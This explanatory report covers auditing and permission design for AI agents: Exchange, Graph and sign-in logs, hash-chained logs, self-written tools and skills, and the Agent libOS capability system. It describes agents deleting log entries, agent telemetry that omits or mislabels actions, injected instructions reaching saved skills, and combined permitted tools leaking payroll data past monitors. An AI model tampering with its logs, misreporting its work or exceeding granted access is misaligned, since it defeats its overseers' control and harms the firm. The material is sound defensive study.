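Graeber traces an email that an agent sent on a user's behalf in May 2026. The subject was "Here is your invoice", and the recipient was outside the company. The request began on a Mac, went to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs use Microsoft's services, and then reached Exchange, the mail service. Three logs recorded parts of this journey. These are the main fields, under Microsoft's names for them:

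| | Exchange | Microsoft Graph | Sign-in log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | AgentId | AppId | AppDisplayName, AppId |
| Person | UserId | UserId | UserPrincipalName |
| Action | Operation, Recipients, Subject | RequestMethod, RequestUri | OperationName |
| Result | ResultStatus | ResponseStatusCode | ResultSignature |
| Time | CreationTime | TimeGenerated | CreatedDateTime |
| Network address | ClientIP | IPAddress | IPAddress |
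| Software | ActorInfoString | UserAgent | UserAgent |
| Permissions | Not listed | Scopes | Oauth Scope Info |
| Link to other logs | UniqueTokenId, ClientRequestId | SignInActivityId, ClientRequestId | UniqueTokenIdentifier |

The Exchange record in Purview, Microsoft's compliance service, shows that an agent sent the message for a particular user at 15:27:05. But the network address in that record belongs to Microsoft. To find the address the request came from, an administrator has to use the request's identifier to find the matching entry in the Graph log.

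The token's identifier matches an entry in the sign-in log, which gives the agent's name, Agent001, and shows that it received its token 20 seconds before the email. Graeber infers that the agent was acting for a person, since no field records it directly. He bases this on two fields, one that marks the program as an agent and one that marks the account as not an agent's.

The three records together are much better evidence than the user's name alone. They also show an email that the sent-mail folder doesn't, because the request told Exchange not to save a copy there. However, the device identifier is blank, perhaps because the company didn't manage the Mac, so an investigator would have to start from the network address and the software description to find the machine.

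### The agent's own account

Agent 365 can also receive records from the agent's software. According to Microsoft's *Agent 365 observability concepts*, the developer's code divides each exchange with a user into steps, such as a model call or a tool call, and sends a record of each step to Microsoft through OpenTelemetry. Agent 365 rejects any record whose agent identifier doesn't match the sender's credential, so one agent can't submit records as another.

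Accepted records go to Defender, Purview and the admin centre. The admin centre reads the agent's identifier and name, the template the agent came from, the caller's identity, the conversation, the channel (such as Teams or Outlook) and any error. Purview can also use the text of requests and responses. An investigator could therefore compare the email in Exchange with what the user asked for.

Records can disappear without an error message. If the code leaves out the step that represents the whole exchange, the agent doesn't appear in the admin centre's inventory, although administrators can still find the other steps through Defender's search. If nobody at the company has a suitable licence, Agent 365 reports success but discards all the records. An empty screen is therefore poor evidence that an agent did nothing, and administrators should run a known test action and check that its record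 arrives.

### What the records can establish

Graeber's records show that software holding the agent's credential sent the email, but not that a model decided to send it. The software was PowerShell, a program for running typed commands and scripts, and a person with the same token could have made the same request. A separate identity for the agent keeps people from being blamed for what their agents do, but someone with access to the agent's credential could use it to shift blame onto the agent.

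The purpose of an action is harder to recover, because neither Exchange's record of a message nor a click's coordinates show why the agent acted. The clerk's prompt would show that the task was to copy totals, which suggests the angry letter was a mistake. To find out whether the agent misread the screen or followed an instruction in an invoice, an investigator also needs the screenshot or text that the agent received just before it clicked.

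A harmful action with valid permissions may not stand out. In Graeber's example, the token included permission to send mail, each step succeeded, and the sign-in log listed the risk as "none". The message's subject and recipient were suspicious, but a firm that sends invoices every day would have many similar messages. Security teams can find risky setups by searching for unusual combinations, such as a newly discovered agent that approves its own actions on an administrator's computer, but these searches won't catch every harmful action.

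Records from the agent's software are also less reliable than those from Exchange. Agent 365 checks which agent sent a report but can't check whether the report is true. An attacker who controls the agent's code could leave the email out of the report or describe it as a spreadsheet edit. Exchange writes its record separately, so an email there with no matching step in the agent's report is a warning sign.

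### Making changes visible

If the agent runtime keeps its log in a file on the clerk's laptop, under the clerk's account, an agent with the clerk's rights could delete the entry for the letter, and the remaining file would look complete.

A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. A common method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. In practice, nobody can find a second text with the same fingerprint. The software computes one for each entry from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

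hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. If the agent alters entry 40, the entry's stored fingerprint no longer matches, and correcting that fingerprint breaks the match for entry 41. Removing an entry from the middle also causes a mismatch.

An agent that can rewrite the whole file can recompute every fingerprint in the chain. It could also cut off the last ten entries and leave a shorter chain with no errors. The company therefore has to copy the latest fingerprint regularly to a place the agent can't write to. If it does this every minute, the agent can secretly change only the entries made since the last copy. If the copies stop arriving, that is a reason to investigate. These checks can reveal that an entry was changed, but not that it was false when it was written.

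Agent 365 sends its records to Microsoft's servers, so an agent that controls only the laptop can't reach them. The company still has to trust Microsoft and its own administrators. Purview logs when administrators publish, update or remove Copilot agents and when they change some Agent 365 settings, according to Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026). It keeps those records for up to 180 days, or 365 with a more expensive licence, so the standard records may have expired if a firm discovers a problem after seven months.

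### The cost to employees

Detailed records of what an agent does also show what its user is doing. According to Microsoft, Purview can display the text of prompts and responses, and with additional software administrators can see an agent's network requests and the data it sent or received. The records could therefore include an employee's request to reword a complaint about a manager or explain a medical letter. Managers could also use the number and timing of requests to measure how hard people work, even though the company collected that data for security.

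Employees benefit from some of this. The clerk has a strong interest in a record showing that the agent sent the letter. Such a record mostly needs the agent's identity, the action, the recipient and the time, not everything the clerk typed that week. Leaving out all the text would go too far, though, because only the full command or transcript would have exposed the theft of files from Cowork.

A reasonable compromise is to record actions for everyone, but store prompts, responses and screenshots separately and for less time. Viewing them could require a specific incident and the agreement of two people, one of them outside the employee's chain of command. The system should log each viewing, and employees should know in advance what it keeps.

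The chain in a tamper-evident log can contain a fingerprint of each prompt instead of its text, so the company can delete the text early and still verify the remaining entries. Someone could guess the wording of a short prompt and check whether its fingerprint matches. To prevent this, the software can add a long random number to each prompt before computing the fingerprint, then delete that number along with the text.

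## Tools an agent writes for itself: what changes for permissions

Microsoft Defender can list the MCP servers that an agent uses, and an administrator can review the list before allowing the agent on company computers. The list becomes incomplete as soon as the agent writes a runtime-created tool, which is a program or skill that it writes while working and can then call like any other tool. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) surveys agents that change parts of themselves, including their tools, prompts, memory and the model itself.

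### From a gap to a saved tool

Suppose a supplier starts sending the clerks' firm its invoices in compressed archives. The agent can read files and run Python code, but it has no tool for unpacking an archive and finding the totals. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, built a test agent that would handle this in roughly the following way:

1. The model plans the job, looks through its existing tools and finds none that fits.
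2. It writes a Python function, perhaps `read_invoice_archive`, with a description and a list of inputs and outputs.
3. The runtime runs the function on this week's archive and returns the result. If the result is an error, the model can revise the code.
4. The runtime saves the function as an MCP tool.
5. Next week, the runtime includes the saved tool in the list it sends to the model, and the model calls it by name.

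The test in the third step shows that the tool works on this week's archive, but not what it would do with a damaged or malicious one. Shao and colleagues instructed their agent to create only general, reusable tools and promised it a reward for helpful ones, but their rules for creating tools didn't mention security. Generality also conflicts with least privilege, because a general function accepts any path the agent gives it, even though handling this supplier's archives requires access to only one folder.

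An agent can also save its work as a skill that contains a script. When the agent later uses the skill, the runtime runs the script and returns only the output, as Li, Wu and colleagues explain in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). Unless the model opens the file, it doesn't see the code again and relies on a short description that it may have written weeks earlier, during a different job.

### What a list of names can't cover

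Suppose the firm has approved three tools for the agent: `read_file`, `edit_spreadsheet` and `run_python`. The new archive reader isn't on the list, so the runtime has to refuse it, accept it or prompt someone to decide.

Refusing the saved tool removes the benefit of having saved it and may not add much safety. The agent can still paste the same code into `run_python` every week, because the firm approved `run_python` for any code.

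If the runtime automatically accepts a tool the agent wrote, the tool's code usually runs with the runtime's rights. An archive reader, for example, needs access to one folder but may also be able to open the mailbox and the payroll files. It has these rights through ambient authority, meaning it got them from the program that loaded it, although nobody decided to grant them.

Asking the clerk sounds better, but a clerk who can't judge one line of shell code can't judge a page of Python either.

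Even a careful approval can become outdated if the agent later rewrites the tool. For example, the agent might change `read_invoice_archive` to handle another supplier's format, and a list of approved names would still permit it. The runtime can prevent this by approving a fingerprint of the code instead of the name, much as OpenClaw does for scripts on paired computers. The fingerprint has to cover the script itself, unlike OpenShell's check on new programs, which identifies only Node and not the script that Node runs. Even if the fingerprint matches, the tool can behave differently if its settings file has changed or if it downloads part of its code when it runs.

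### Two permitted actions in one tool

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, point out that a tool for reading files and a tool for sending email are each harmless in ordinary use, but together they can send private files out of the company. Tools that people write can combine in the same way, but an agent that writes its own tools keeps adding more after the review. With n tools there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 tools make 45 pairs and 40 tools make 780. Most of these pairs are harmless, but nobody is likely to review them all.

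A tool that an agent writes at runtime can also combine separately approved operations in a single call. A firm might let the agent read the payroll folder for one job and post to a supplier's website for another. The agent then writes `update_supplier`, which looks up a contact person in a payroll file and posts the entire record to the supplier's site. A rule that checks tool names has only the harmless-sounding name of one call to go on. Checking files and connections would cover both operations, but the rule would still allow them because the firm approved each one.

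Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa's proposal is meant to block dangerous combinations within one session, but work saved between sessions can bypass it even if nobody intends that. If one tool saves payroll figures to a shared folder on Monday and another posts the folder's contents on Friday, neither session contains the whole combination. To block this, the system would have to track data across sessions.

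### How often saved tools go wrong

Shao and colleagues tested tool creation with 25 pairs of tasks, each built around a different type of security flaw. The first task in each pair was harmless, and the agent could create a tool while doing it. The second was similar but risky. In one pair, the agent had to unpack an ordinary archive, then one that could contain file names pointing outside the destination folder.

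Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as the judge, decided whether the agent handled the second task safely and, if not, where the problem was. These are the results for the eight models:

| Model | Unsafe on the second task | Because the saved tool was flawed | Because the agent used a sound tool unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 32% | 36% |
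| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 48% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 32% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 24% | 32% |
| Average | 65.5% | 34.5% | 31% |

The average rate in the study was 65.5%. The figure of "over 76%" in its introduction, which Lin and colleagues repeat, was the rate for the worst model.

The last two columns matter most for permissions. Nearly half of the unsafe results came from sound tools, usually because the agent left out a safety check before or after calling them. Even a perfect scan of every new tool would have missed those cases. Shao and colleagues suggest scanning a tool before the agent saves it and having a model judge it again before each reuse, but they didn't test this.

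With 25 cases, each case is worth four percentage points, so the table can't reliably rank the models. The model with the best score was also the judge. Shao and colleagues chose the second tasks to be risky, so the rates don't show how often saved tools cause trouble in ordinary use. The results don't include a comparison with an agent that writes new code for every task, which might make the same mistakes just as often. The study therefore shows that a saved tool can carry a flaw into later work, but not how much reuse adds to the risk. All eight models are now old, so current ones may do better.

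### An address with the right ending

In one of the study's examples, the agent had to write a function that checks whether a web address belongs to a given domain. Its test was essentially this:

```
host.endswith(domain)
```

If the domain is example.com, the function accepts any address whose name ends with those letters:

| Address | Belongs to example.com? | Accepted by the tool? |
|---|---|---|
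| example.com | Yes | Yes |
| www.example.com | Yes | Yes |
| malicious_example.com | No | Yes |

The third address is a different site that anyone might own. The agent had assumed that a name with the right ending belongs to the domain, but a domain name consists of parts separated by dots, and only a whole part counts. The repair is to require either the exact name or a dot in front of it:

```
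host == domain or host.endswith("." + domain)
```

The repaired version rejects the third address because the character before "example.com" is an underscore.

The mistake did no harm in the first task, and testing the tool on a few ordinary addresses would not have revealed it. In the second task, the agent had a list of addresses and had to decide where to redirect visitors if an address didn't match its domain. This was a security decision, and the agent reused the same code to make it. The tool accepted the look-alike site as genuine.

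In another example, the tool had no coding error. GPT-4.1 wrote a tool that makes two folders identical, because the user wanted a test system's settings to match those of a development system. Later, the user asked the agent to update one database file among the live system's settings, and it chose the same tool. To make the folders identical, the tool would have deleted all of the live system's other settings files. A security scan would probably have passed the tool, since it worked as described. But the second task needed permission to replace one file, and the tool used permission to delete a whole folder's contents.

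### Over-privilege as a relation to the task

The folder tool was acceptable for one request and far too powerful for the next. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, build their definition of over-privilege on this kind of difference. It covers actions that matter for security, such as reading sensitive data, sending data out, running commands or making lasting changes. If a skill performs such an action a while carrying out a request p, the action is over-privileged when:

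not Auth(a, p) or Unnec(a, p)

Auth(a, p) means that the request permits the action, including its data, destination and side effects. Unnec(a, p) means that the action is unnecessary, which SkillScope tests by removing the action and running the skill again. The action is unnecessary if the new run still achieves the user's goal and keeps the steps and effects that the request requires.

Wu and colleagues found a published skill, deep-work, that records and charts periods of concentrated work. When the user asks for the last seven days, the skill has to read the local records and show the chart. But its instructions also tell the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram, along with the computer's network settings and traces of past commands. The request didn't authorise any of this, and the user would get the same chart without it.

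The definition is useful because it can be applied without judging whether the skill as a whole is malicious. But the test for necessity can be too strict. If a skill backs up a spreadsheet before editing it, removing the backup doesn't change the finished spreadsheet, so a sensible precaution could count as over-privileged. The test can also go wrong when a skill reads the same totals from the mailbox and a shared folder. The skill still works if either source is removed, so both may count as unnecessary even though the job needs one of them.

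SkillScope applies the definition in four stages. It first builds a graph of the actions in the skill's written instructions and scripts, linking them by order, data and controlling conditions. A language model then picks out actions that may go beyond the skill's stated purpose. Next, SkillScope writes user requests that should lead to each suspicious action. Finally, it runs each request with and without the action, and a model judges the results.

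On 200 human-labelled skills, SkillScope found 95 of the 100 over-privileged ones and wrongly flagged six of the 100 others. Wu and colleagues then ran it on 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, and it confirmed over-privileged actions in 6,590 (9.6%). People who checked 300 of these agreed with about 94% after weighting. Over-privileged actions also appeared in 42% of the 16,743 requests that SkillScope generated, but those requests were designed to reach suspicious actions, so over-privileged actions are presumably less common in ordinary use.

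The written instructions accounted for at least part of the excess in 5,541 of the 6,590 skills, compared with 1,498 for scripts. Software that scans only code would therefore miss the excess in most of these skills. The same is probably true of skills that agents write for themselves, since those also combine instructions with code, but Wu and colleagues studied only published skills.

SkillScope can also repair a skill by putting a condition in front of each excessive action, such as sending the report only if the user asked for that. On the 95 skills it had correctly flagged, this reduced the number of over-privileged actions, counted separately for each request, from 472 to 54. All 249 legitimate test tasks still succeeded, compared with 144 when SkillScope deleted the actions instead. But the condition is usually a sentence added to the instructions, so it works only if the model follows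 it. Wu and colleagues report that models sometimes missed it in a long, complicated skill. They also appear to have tested the repaired skills with the same requests they used to find the problems, so the conditions might fail more often on unfamiliar requests.

The full process used about 47,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per skill. A marketplace can run it once for each version it publishes. An agent that writes and revises tools every day would need a new check after each revision and would have to wait for the result before using the tool.

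### Approval that outlasts the version

Li and colleagues describe a gap between what users approve when they install a skill and what the skill can then do. Users read the list of actions the skill declares, but their approval lets the skill direct any action the agent is able to take. The approval lasts through all future sessions. It also still applies if the skill's text changes, because it is tied to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version.

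Whoever controls the next version of a published skill inherits the trust that users gave to the last one. When a skill is created at runtime, the agent itself writes the next version, and a stranger's email that it has read may influence what it writes.

The standard format for skills has an optional field where the author can list the tools a skill may use, but it doesn't require a runtime to enforce the list. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code applies the list when authorising tool use, while Anthropic's kit for building other agents doesn't read it. A company that tests a skill in one program can therefore lose the restriction by moving the skill to another.

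Removing a skill may not undo its effects. Many agents read a file of standing instructions whenever they start. A skill that can write files could add a line to that file, and the line would influence later sessions even if they don't use the skill.

Lin and colleagues compared how two open-source agents handle new skills. Hermes reviews its own conversations every few turns and saves what it learns as executable skills, without asking the user. Its security scanner checks skills that people install from outside, but not the ones Hermes writes. OpenClaw, in the setup tested, holds each proposed skill until the user approves it.

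They gave both agents 40 harmful test inputs, three times each, with GPT-5 as the model:

| Route into the agent | Harmful inputs that became saved skills |
|---|---|
| Hermes writes the skill itself, without a scan | 40 of 40 |
| Hermes installs the skill after a scan | 39 of 40 |
| OpenClaw proposes the skill and waits for approval | None without the user's consent |

The agent writes skills after reading documents and web pages, so the contents of those pages can end up in a skill that the system trusts. Hermes's designers had assumed that any skill the agent wrote was safe. The second row suggests that scanning every skill, wherever it came from, would have helped very little, because the scanner stopped only one of the 40 inputs even when it ran.

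Lin and colleagues count all 40 inputs to OpenClaw as blocked because they were waiting for approval, but they didn't measure how many a real user would have rejected. Users might have approved many of them, since the people in Anthropic's test let most dangerous commands through. OpenClaw's design does guarantee that someone has a chance to refuse a new skill, and Hermes's users didn't get that chance.

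### Is this only code in a sandbox?

A sceptic could argue that runtime-created tools need no special treatment, since coding agents write and run new programs all day. Codex's sandbox limits every program that a command starts, whatever its name and whoever wrote it. If a runtime-created tool runs in a sandbox with access to one folder and no network, it can reach only that folder, so the company doesn't need to put the tool on a list or even read its code.

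This argument is good and, for a single job, nearly complete. A sandbox removes the problem of new names because its limits apply to the running program. The company also no longer has to choose between refusing a tool and giving it all the runtime's rights. If the company discards the sandbox after the job, along with any tools the agent saved there, the main remaining concern is the results that leave it.

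Saving the tool weakens the argument. The faulty domain check would run even in the strictest sandbox, because it only compares two pieces of text. The harm happens later, when other software acts on the wrong answer. A sandbox limits what code can reach but doesn't check whether its output is right, and each time the tool is reused, more can depend on that output than when the agent tested it.

A sandbox also doesn't record where a tool came from. Suppose the firm learns in March that an invoice from January contained an injected instruction, and wants to find every tool the agent wrote after reading that invoice. Neither the sandbox's settings nor the tools' names would identify them. The firm needs a record, made when the agent saves each tool, that lists the task, the documents the agent had read, the tests it had run and the code's fingerprint. Lin and colleagues add that a self-written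 tool has no outside author who could vouch for it, and that the agent that wrote it is often the one that checks it.

Such a record also helps a company undo mistakes. Ren and colleagues describe changes to an agent's tools and prompts as typically easier to reverse than changes to the model. Lin and colleagues argue that tool collections grow in practice and hardly ever shrink, so a bad tool is likely to stay. Deleting the tool's file is easy, but it is much harder to find the later tools that copied its code and the spreadsheets that contain its results, and without a record nobody would know where to look for them.

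The most serious gap appears when a later task has wider rights. Suppose the archive reader contains a line that sends a copy of each invoice to an outside address, perhaps because the model borrowed code that reported errors that way. In January, the sandbox has no network access, so the line fails. The code ignores the failure and the totals are correct, so the tool passes its test. In March, the firm gives the agent network access for a different task that also involves an archive, and the agent calls the old tool. The tool's code and fingerprint have not changed, and the sandbox has enforced its rules correctly both times. Unless the new network rules happen to block that address, the invoices leave the company, although nobody decided that the archive reader should have network access.

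A company can reduce this risk by keeping saved tools in the sandbox where the agent made them. If a tool has to move to a sandbox with wider rights, the company can treat it as new, test it again under those rights and check which addresses it tries to contact. Agent libOS, a research design, goes further by separating the tools an agent has from the rights it holds.

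## Agent libOS: letting an agent add tools without adding authority

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a research prototype built on the rule that a new tool may change what an agent can attempt but gives the agent no new right over existing files, networks or services.

Agent libOS is a library operating system, an ordinary program that runs on top of the real operating system and provides similar services. It treats each agent as a process with its own identity, working folder, memory, tools and rights.

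### What a capability contains

The rights come as capabilities. A capability here is an explicit grant that the runtime can check, and it specifies:

- the resource, such as one folder or one function of a registered service
- the rights, such as reading or writing
- whether to allow the action, refuse it or ask a person
- who issued the grant and who holds it
- any expiry date or limit on the number of uses
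- the earlier grant it came from, if an agent passed it on.

A capability that forbids an action overrides one that allows it. An agent can narrow a capability when passing it on, but cannot widen it.

Holding a capability isn't enough by itself. When an agent p makes a request r, the action goes ahead only if:

live(p) and cap(p, r) and ceiling(p, r) and approved(p, r) and budget(p, r) and primitive(r)

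In words, the agent's process is still active, it holds a matching capability, and the request is within any ceiling the operator has set for the task. A fixed policy or a person has approved the request, and the agent has enough budget left. The request also goes through a primitive, the function that accesses the resource.

Meeting one condition does not make up for failing another. If the clerk's agent has a long-standing capability to edit every spreadsheet, but the ceiling for the invoice job covers only one folder, the agent can edit only the spreadsheets in that folder. A broad ceiling doesn't grant any rights, so the agent still can't do anything its capabilities don't cover.

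### One tool under different grants

Suppose the agent writes the archive reader again, this time inside Agent libOS. In outline, with simplified names, the code could be:

```
export async function run(args, libos) {
  const archive = await libos.syscall("read_file",
                                      { path: args.path });
  return findTotals(archive);
}
```

The tool then goes through these steps:

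1. The agent submits the code with a description of its inputs and some tests.
2. Agent libOS checks the code's size and imports, rejects some risky programming techniques and runs the tests.
3. It adds the tool to this agent's list. The agent's capabilities stay the same.
4. When the model calls the tool, the code runs in Deno, a program for running TypeScript, with Deno's permissions switched off. The code can't open a file, use the network or start another program.
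5. The code's only way to reach anything outside is `libos.syscall`, which sends a request to Agent libOS.
6. The file primitive converts the path to a standard form and checks the conditions above before it opens anything.

Zhang treats the restricted interpreter and the checks at the primitive as the security boundary. The code checks in the second step are not part of it and may miss something dangerous.

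The result of a call depends on the agent's capability:

| The agent may read | The tool requests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `invoices/` | `invoices/march.zip` | The tool returns the totals |
| `invoices/` | `payroll/march.zip` | Refused |
| `contracts/` | `invoices/march.zip` | Refused |

The same design helps with the archive reader that secretly sends a copy of each invoice to an outside address. Generated code can't give Agent libOS a web address. It has to name a service that the operator has registered, and the agent needs a capability for that service. Giving the agent general network access for a new job therefore wouldn't let the hidden line of code start sending invoices out.

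However, capabilities belong to the agent rather than to its individual tools, so if the agent later gets the right to send files to a registered service, an old tool that names the same service can use that right too. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) instead proposes that a privileged step assign each newly discovered tool its own scope before the agent can use it. That would keep the archive reader from using the new service, but someone or something has to work out the right scope for every tool.

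### Skills and child agents

Loading a skill adds its instructions to the agent's prompt and its tools to the agent's list. A skill can declare that it needs access to the mailbox, but Agent libOS treats this as information for the operator and does not grant the access. If the agent lacks the capability, the skill still loads normally, but the first attempt to read mail fails.

Agent libOS also takes a snapshot of the skill when loading it, so later changes to the files don't reach the agent unnoticed. Unloading the skill removes its instructions and tools but doesn't undo what the skill did. Any capabilities the agent received separately stay in force until they expire or someone revokes them.

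A person can grant an agent a right during the job. The request waits while other agents continue, and the person can approve it by granting a single-use capability. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang explains that an agent can't request very broad rights this way, such as permission to write anywhere on the disk.

An agent can start a child agent by spawning or forking it. A spawned child begins with a goal and, by default, no broad rights over outside resources. A forked child receives selected parts of its parent's memory and a narrowed set of the parent's rights. Work by either child counts against the parent's budget.

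Agent libOS addresses a failure that Surapani and colleagues describe. A user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and an injected instruction in one message requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance subagent but leaves out the read-only restriction, and the subagent has a valid credential to pay. In Agent libOS, a child can't inherit a right to pay that its parent never had. But the payment could still go through if the operator had separately given the finance subagent that right and no ceiling or approval rule stopped it.

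### After a crash

Suppose the agent sends the spreadsheet to the manager and the computer loses power before the mail service replies. After a restart, an ordinary runtime might send the spreadsheet again. A duplicate email is a nuisance, but a duplicate payment could be expensive.

Agent libOS records each planned action before it contacts an outside service, and records the outcome afterwards. If it finds a planned action with no recorded outcome after a crash, it marks the action as unknown and doesn't repeat it. It can then request a receipt if the service supports that, or otherwise flag the job for a person.

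An agent can also return to a saved checkpoint. Agent libOS then restores only the old rights that still fit the current limits, and a revoked capability stays revoked. Returning to a checkpoint doesn't undo anything that happened outside the runtime, such as sending a letter.

Zhang tested recovery by stopping the program at six points, and it behaved correctly each time. In a larger test, the program found and resolved all 1,000 unfinished actions among 100,000 records.

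### Tests with scripts and with a model

The main evaluation consists of 33 tasks in which a script, not a model, chooses the actions. An earlier set of 27 included attempts to read secrets, delete forbidden files and gain rights through skills, new tools or child agents. Zhang compared the full system with three simpler arrangements and with versions that each lacked one protection:

| | Tasks completed | Tasks without a safety failure | Forbidden actions among those performed | Permitted actions refused |
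|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct tool calls | 91% | 39% | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 |
| Tool calls with confirmation | 94% | 39% | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 |
| Tools blocked by category | 73% | 39% | 20 of 29 | 15 of 24 |
| Full Agent libOS | 100% | 100% | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 |
| Without approval at the primitive | 97% | 100% | 0 of 118 | 0 of 118 |
| Without separate memory areas | 100% | 94% | 2 of 121 | 0 of 119 |
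| Without narrower rights for forked children | 100% | 97% | 1 of 120 | 0 of 119 |

The last two rows are the most informative because removing a protection let through the kind of action that protection should stop. Removing approval at the primitive caused one failed task but no forbidden actions, so this test provides no evidence that the approval step adds safety.

The first three rows are a weak comparison because Zhang built these arrangements by leaving out parts of Agent libOS, and the one that blocks tools by category isn't a real sandbox. The rows show what happens without those parts, but not how Agent libOS would compare with Codex or OpenShell.

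The full system lost no tasks, but the earlier version blocked 7% of permitted actions. All of these came from three attempts to use features, such as new packages or child agents, that needed extra rights nobody had granted in advance. Companies may have the same problem with jobs the tests don't cover.

Zhang also ran 12 jobs with a real model, three each in software maintenance, web browsing, research and data analysis. All 12 succeeded without a safety failure. With so few runs, the true failure rate could still plausibly be about a quarter, and the results come from a single model.

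Another 15 pairs of runs compared loading tools through skills with showing the model every tool at the start. Both methods got the right result in all 15 cases, but each had two runs that went wrong in some other way, such as not ending properly. Loading tools through skills reduced the text sent to the model by 32% but required 80% more model calls.

Those figures measure the overhead of skills, but Zhang doesn't report how much the permission checks slow an agent down. The earlier version took 47.5 seconds to run its 27 scripted tasks, but there is no comparable time for the other arrangements, so that doesn't show the slowdown either.

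### What the operator has to trust

The guarantees depend on several things outside the agent's control working correctly: the Agent libOS code, the Python interpreter, the database, the real operating system and the people who approve requests. Anyone who can edit the database directly can also change the activity records, which aren't tamper-evident.

Operators can add modules, which are Python extensions that load at startup. A module runs in the same program as the permission checks and has all of that program's rights, unrestricted by capabilities. Agent libOS compares a fingerprint of the module's code with the one the operator accepted. This check detects changes to the module but doesn't show that the accepted code was safe.

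MCP servers on the same computer and shell programs that the agent has permission to start also run with the rights of the user's account. Agent libOS checks whether the agent may call them but can't control everything they do afterwards. When a company needs stronger isolation, Zhang recommends running such programs in containers or virtual machines, which would limit what the programs can do while Agent libOS governs the agent's requests.

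### Properly granted rights that do harm together

The `update_supplier` tool, which posts a payroll record to a supplier's website, would pass every capability check if the agent properly held both rights the tool uses.

Agent libOS separately checks where data may go. It labels data by attributes such as confidentiality and owner, and the operator registers each outside destination with the kinds of data it may receive. The payroll record would fail this check if the supplier's site weren't cleared to receive it. A person can release one record to one destination, but the release works only once and the label stays on the data. Passing the record through a child agent doesn't remove the label either.

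This solves the payroll case, provided that the operator has labelled the folder and the website correctly. But the protection ends once the data reaches a file, a shell program or an outside service. So if one tool saves payroll figures to a shared folder, another tool could still leak them in a later session.

Some harmful combinations don't involve the agent handling the data. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that can't read sensitive files but can approve someone else's access to them. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) reports that a deployed monitor of delegated tasks missed harm done through an authorised action, with no attacker involved.

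*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an even harder case. An assistant scheduling a meeting may reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. Suppose it offers Tuesday if Monday's appointment is an ordinary meeting, and Thursday if that appointment is a confidential interview. Both days are free, and neither message mentions the interview, but the choice of day depends on whether there is one.

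The rule that the assistant breaks compares two runs, t and t′:

if request(t) = request(t′) and free(t) = free(t′), then offer(t) = offer(t′)

A single run can't break this rule, because a run always matches itself. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor therefore can't detect any violation if it examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. Agent libOS could hold back every message the assistant writes after reading the reasons, but this would also block harmless replies. Asking a person to approve each message wouldn't help much, because they would see only an ordinary offer of Tuesday or Thursday.

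Other combinations of permitted actions are easier to detect. In a live test by Pandey and colleagues, an agent made individually permitted disclosures that together exceeded the user's consent in 22 of 60 runs. Checking whether each action fitted the task made no measurable difference, but a guard that tracked the combination prevented all of these failures. Limiting how many times a capability can be used is a cruder safeguard, because it counts disclosures without considering what they reveal together.

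### A mail program with wider rights than the agent

If the agent has no capability to send mail but can click "Send" in the clerks' mail program, that program is a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy as a program that uses its own right at the request of someone who lacks it.

If an operator added a module for controlling the screen, Agent libOS could check whether the agent may click. But if the agent clicked "Send" in a mail program, the program would send the message with its own saved password, outside the mail checks in Agent libOS. A desktop can give an agent far more access than its task needs. *TClone* (2026) measured an ordinary desktop that exposed more than 100,000 files to an agent, while the test tasks used only a tiny fraction of them.

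Zhang's browser test avoids the problem by connecting the agent to the browser through a bridge that offers a fixed set of operations, with no way to open arbitrary addresses or cancel an order. The agent had to issue one partial refund in a simulated customer portal and ignore an injected instruction. Each operation is a typed call that capabilities can control, but somebody has to build a bridge for each program.

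Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, propose a more general method. The operator lists every route to an action, including clicks, shell commands, scripts and MCP calls. The same policy applies to all of them, but each approval works for only one route. Just before the action takes effect, the system checks again that the recipient, the data and the agent's rights still match the approval. An agent approved to send a spreadsheet through a connector therefore couldn't use that approval to click "Send" on the angry letter.

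Zhu and Wang tested this on a reference system with 60 routes, and an independent checker accepted all 3,464 recorded runs. The guarantee doesn't cover routes the operator left off the list. It also requires a final check next to the point where the action takes effect. For the letter, that point is in the mail program or the mail service, so the firm would need a product that supports the check or a way to force all outgoing mail through one that does.
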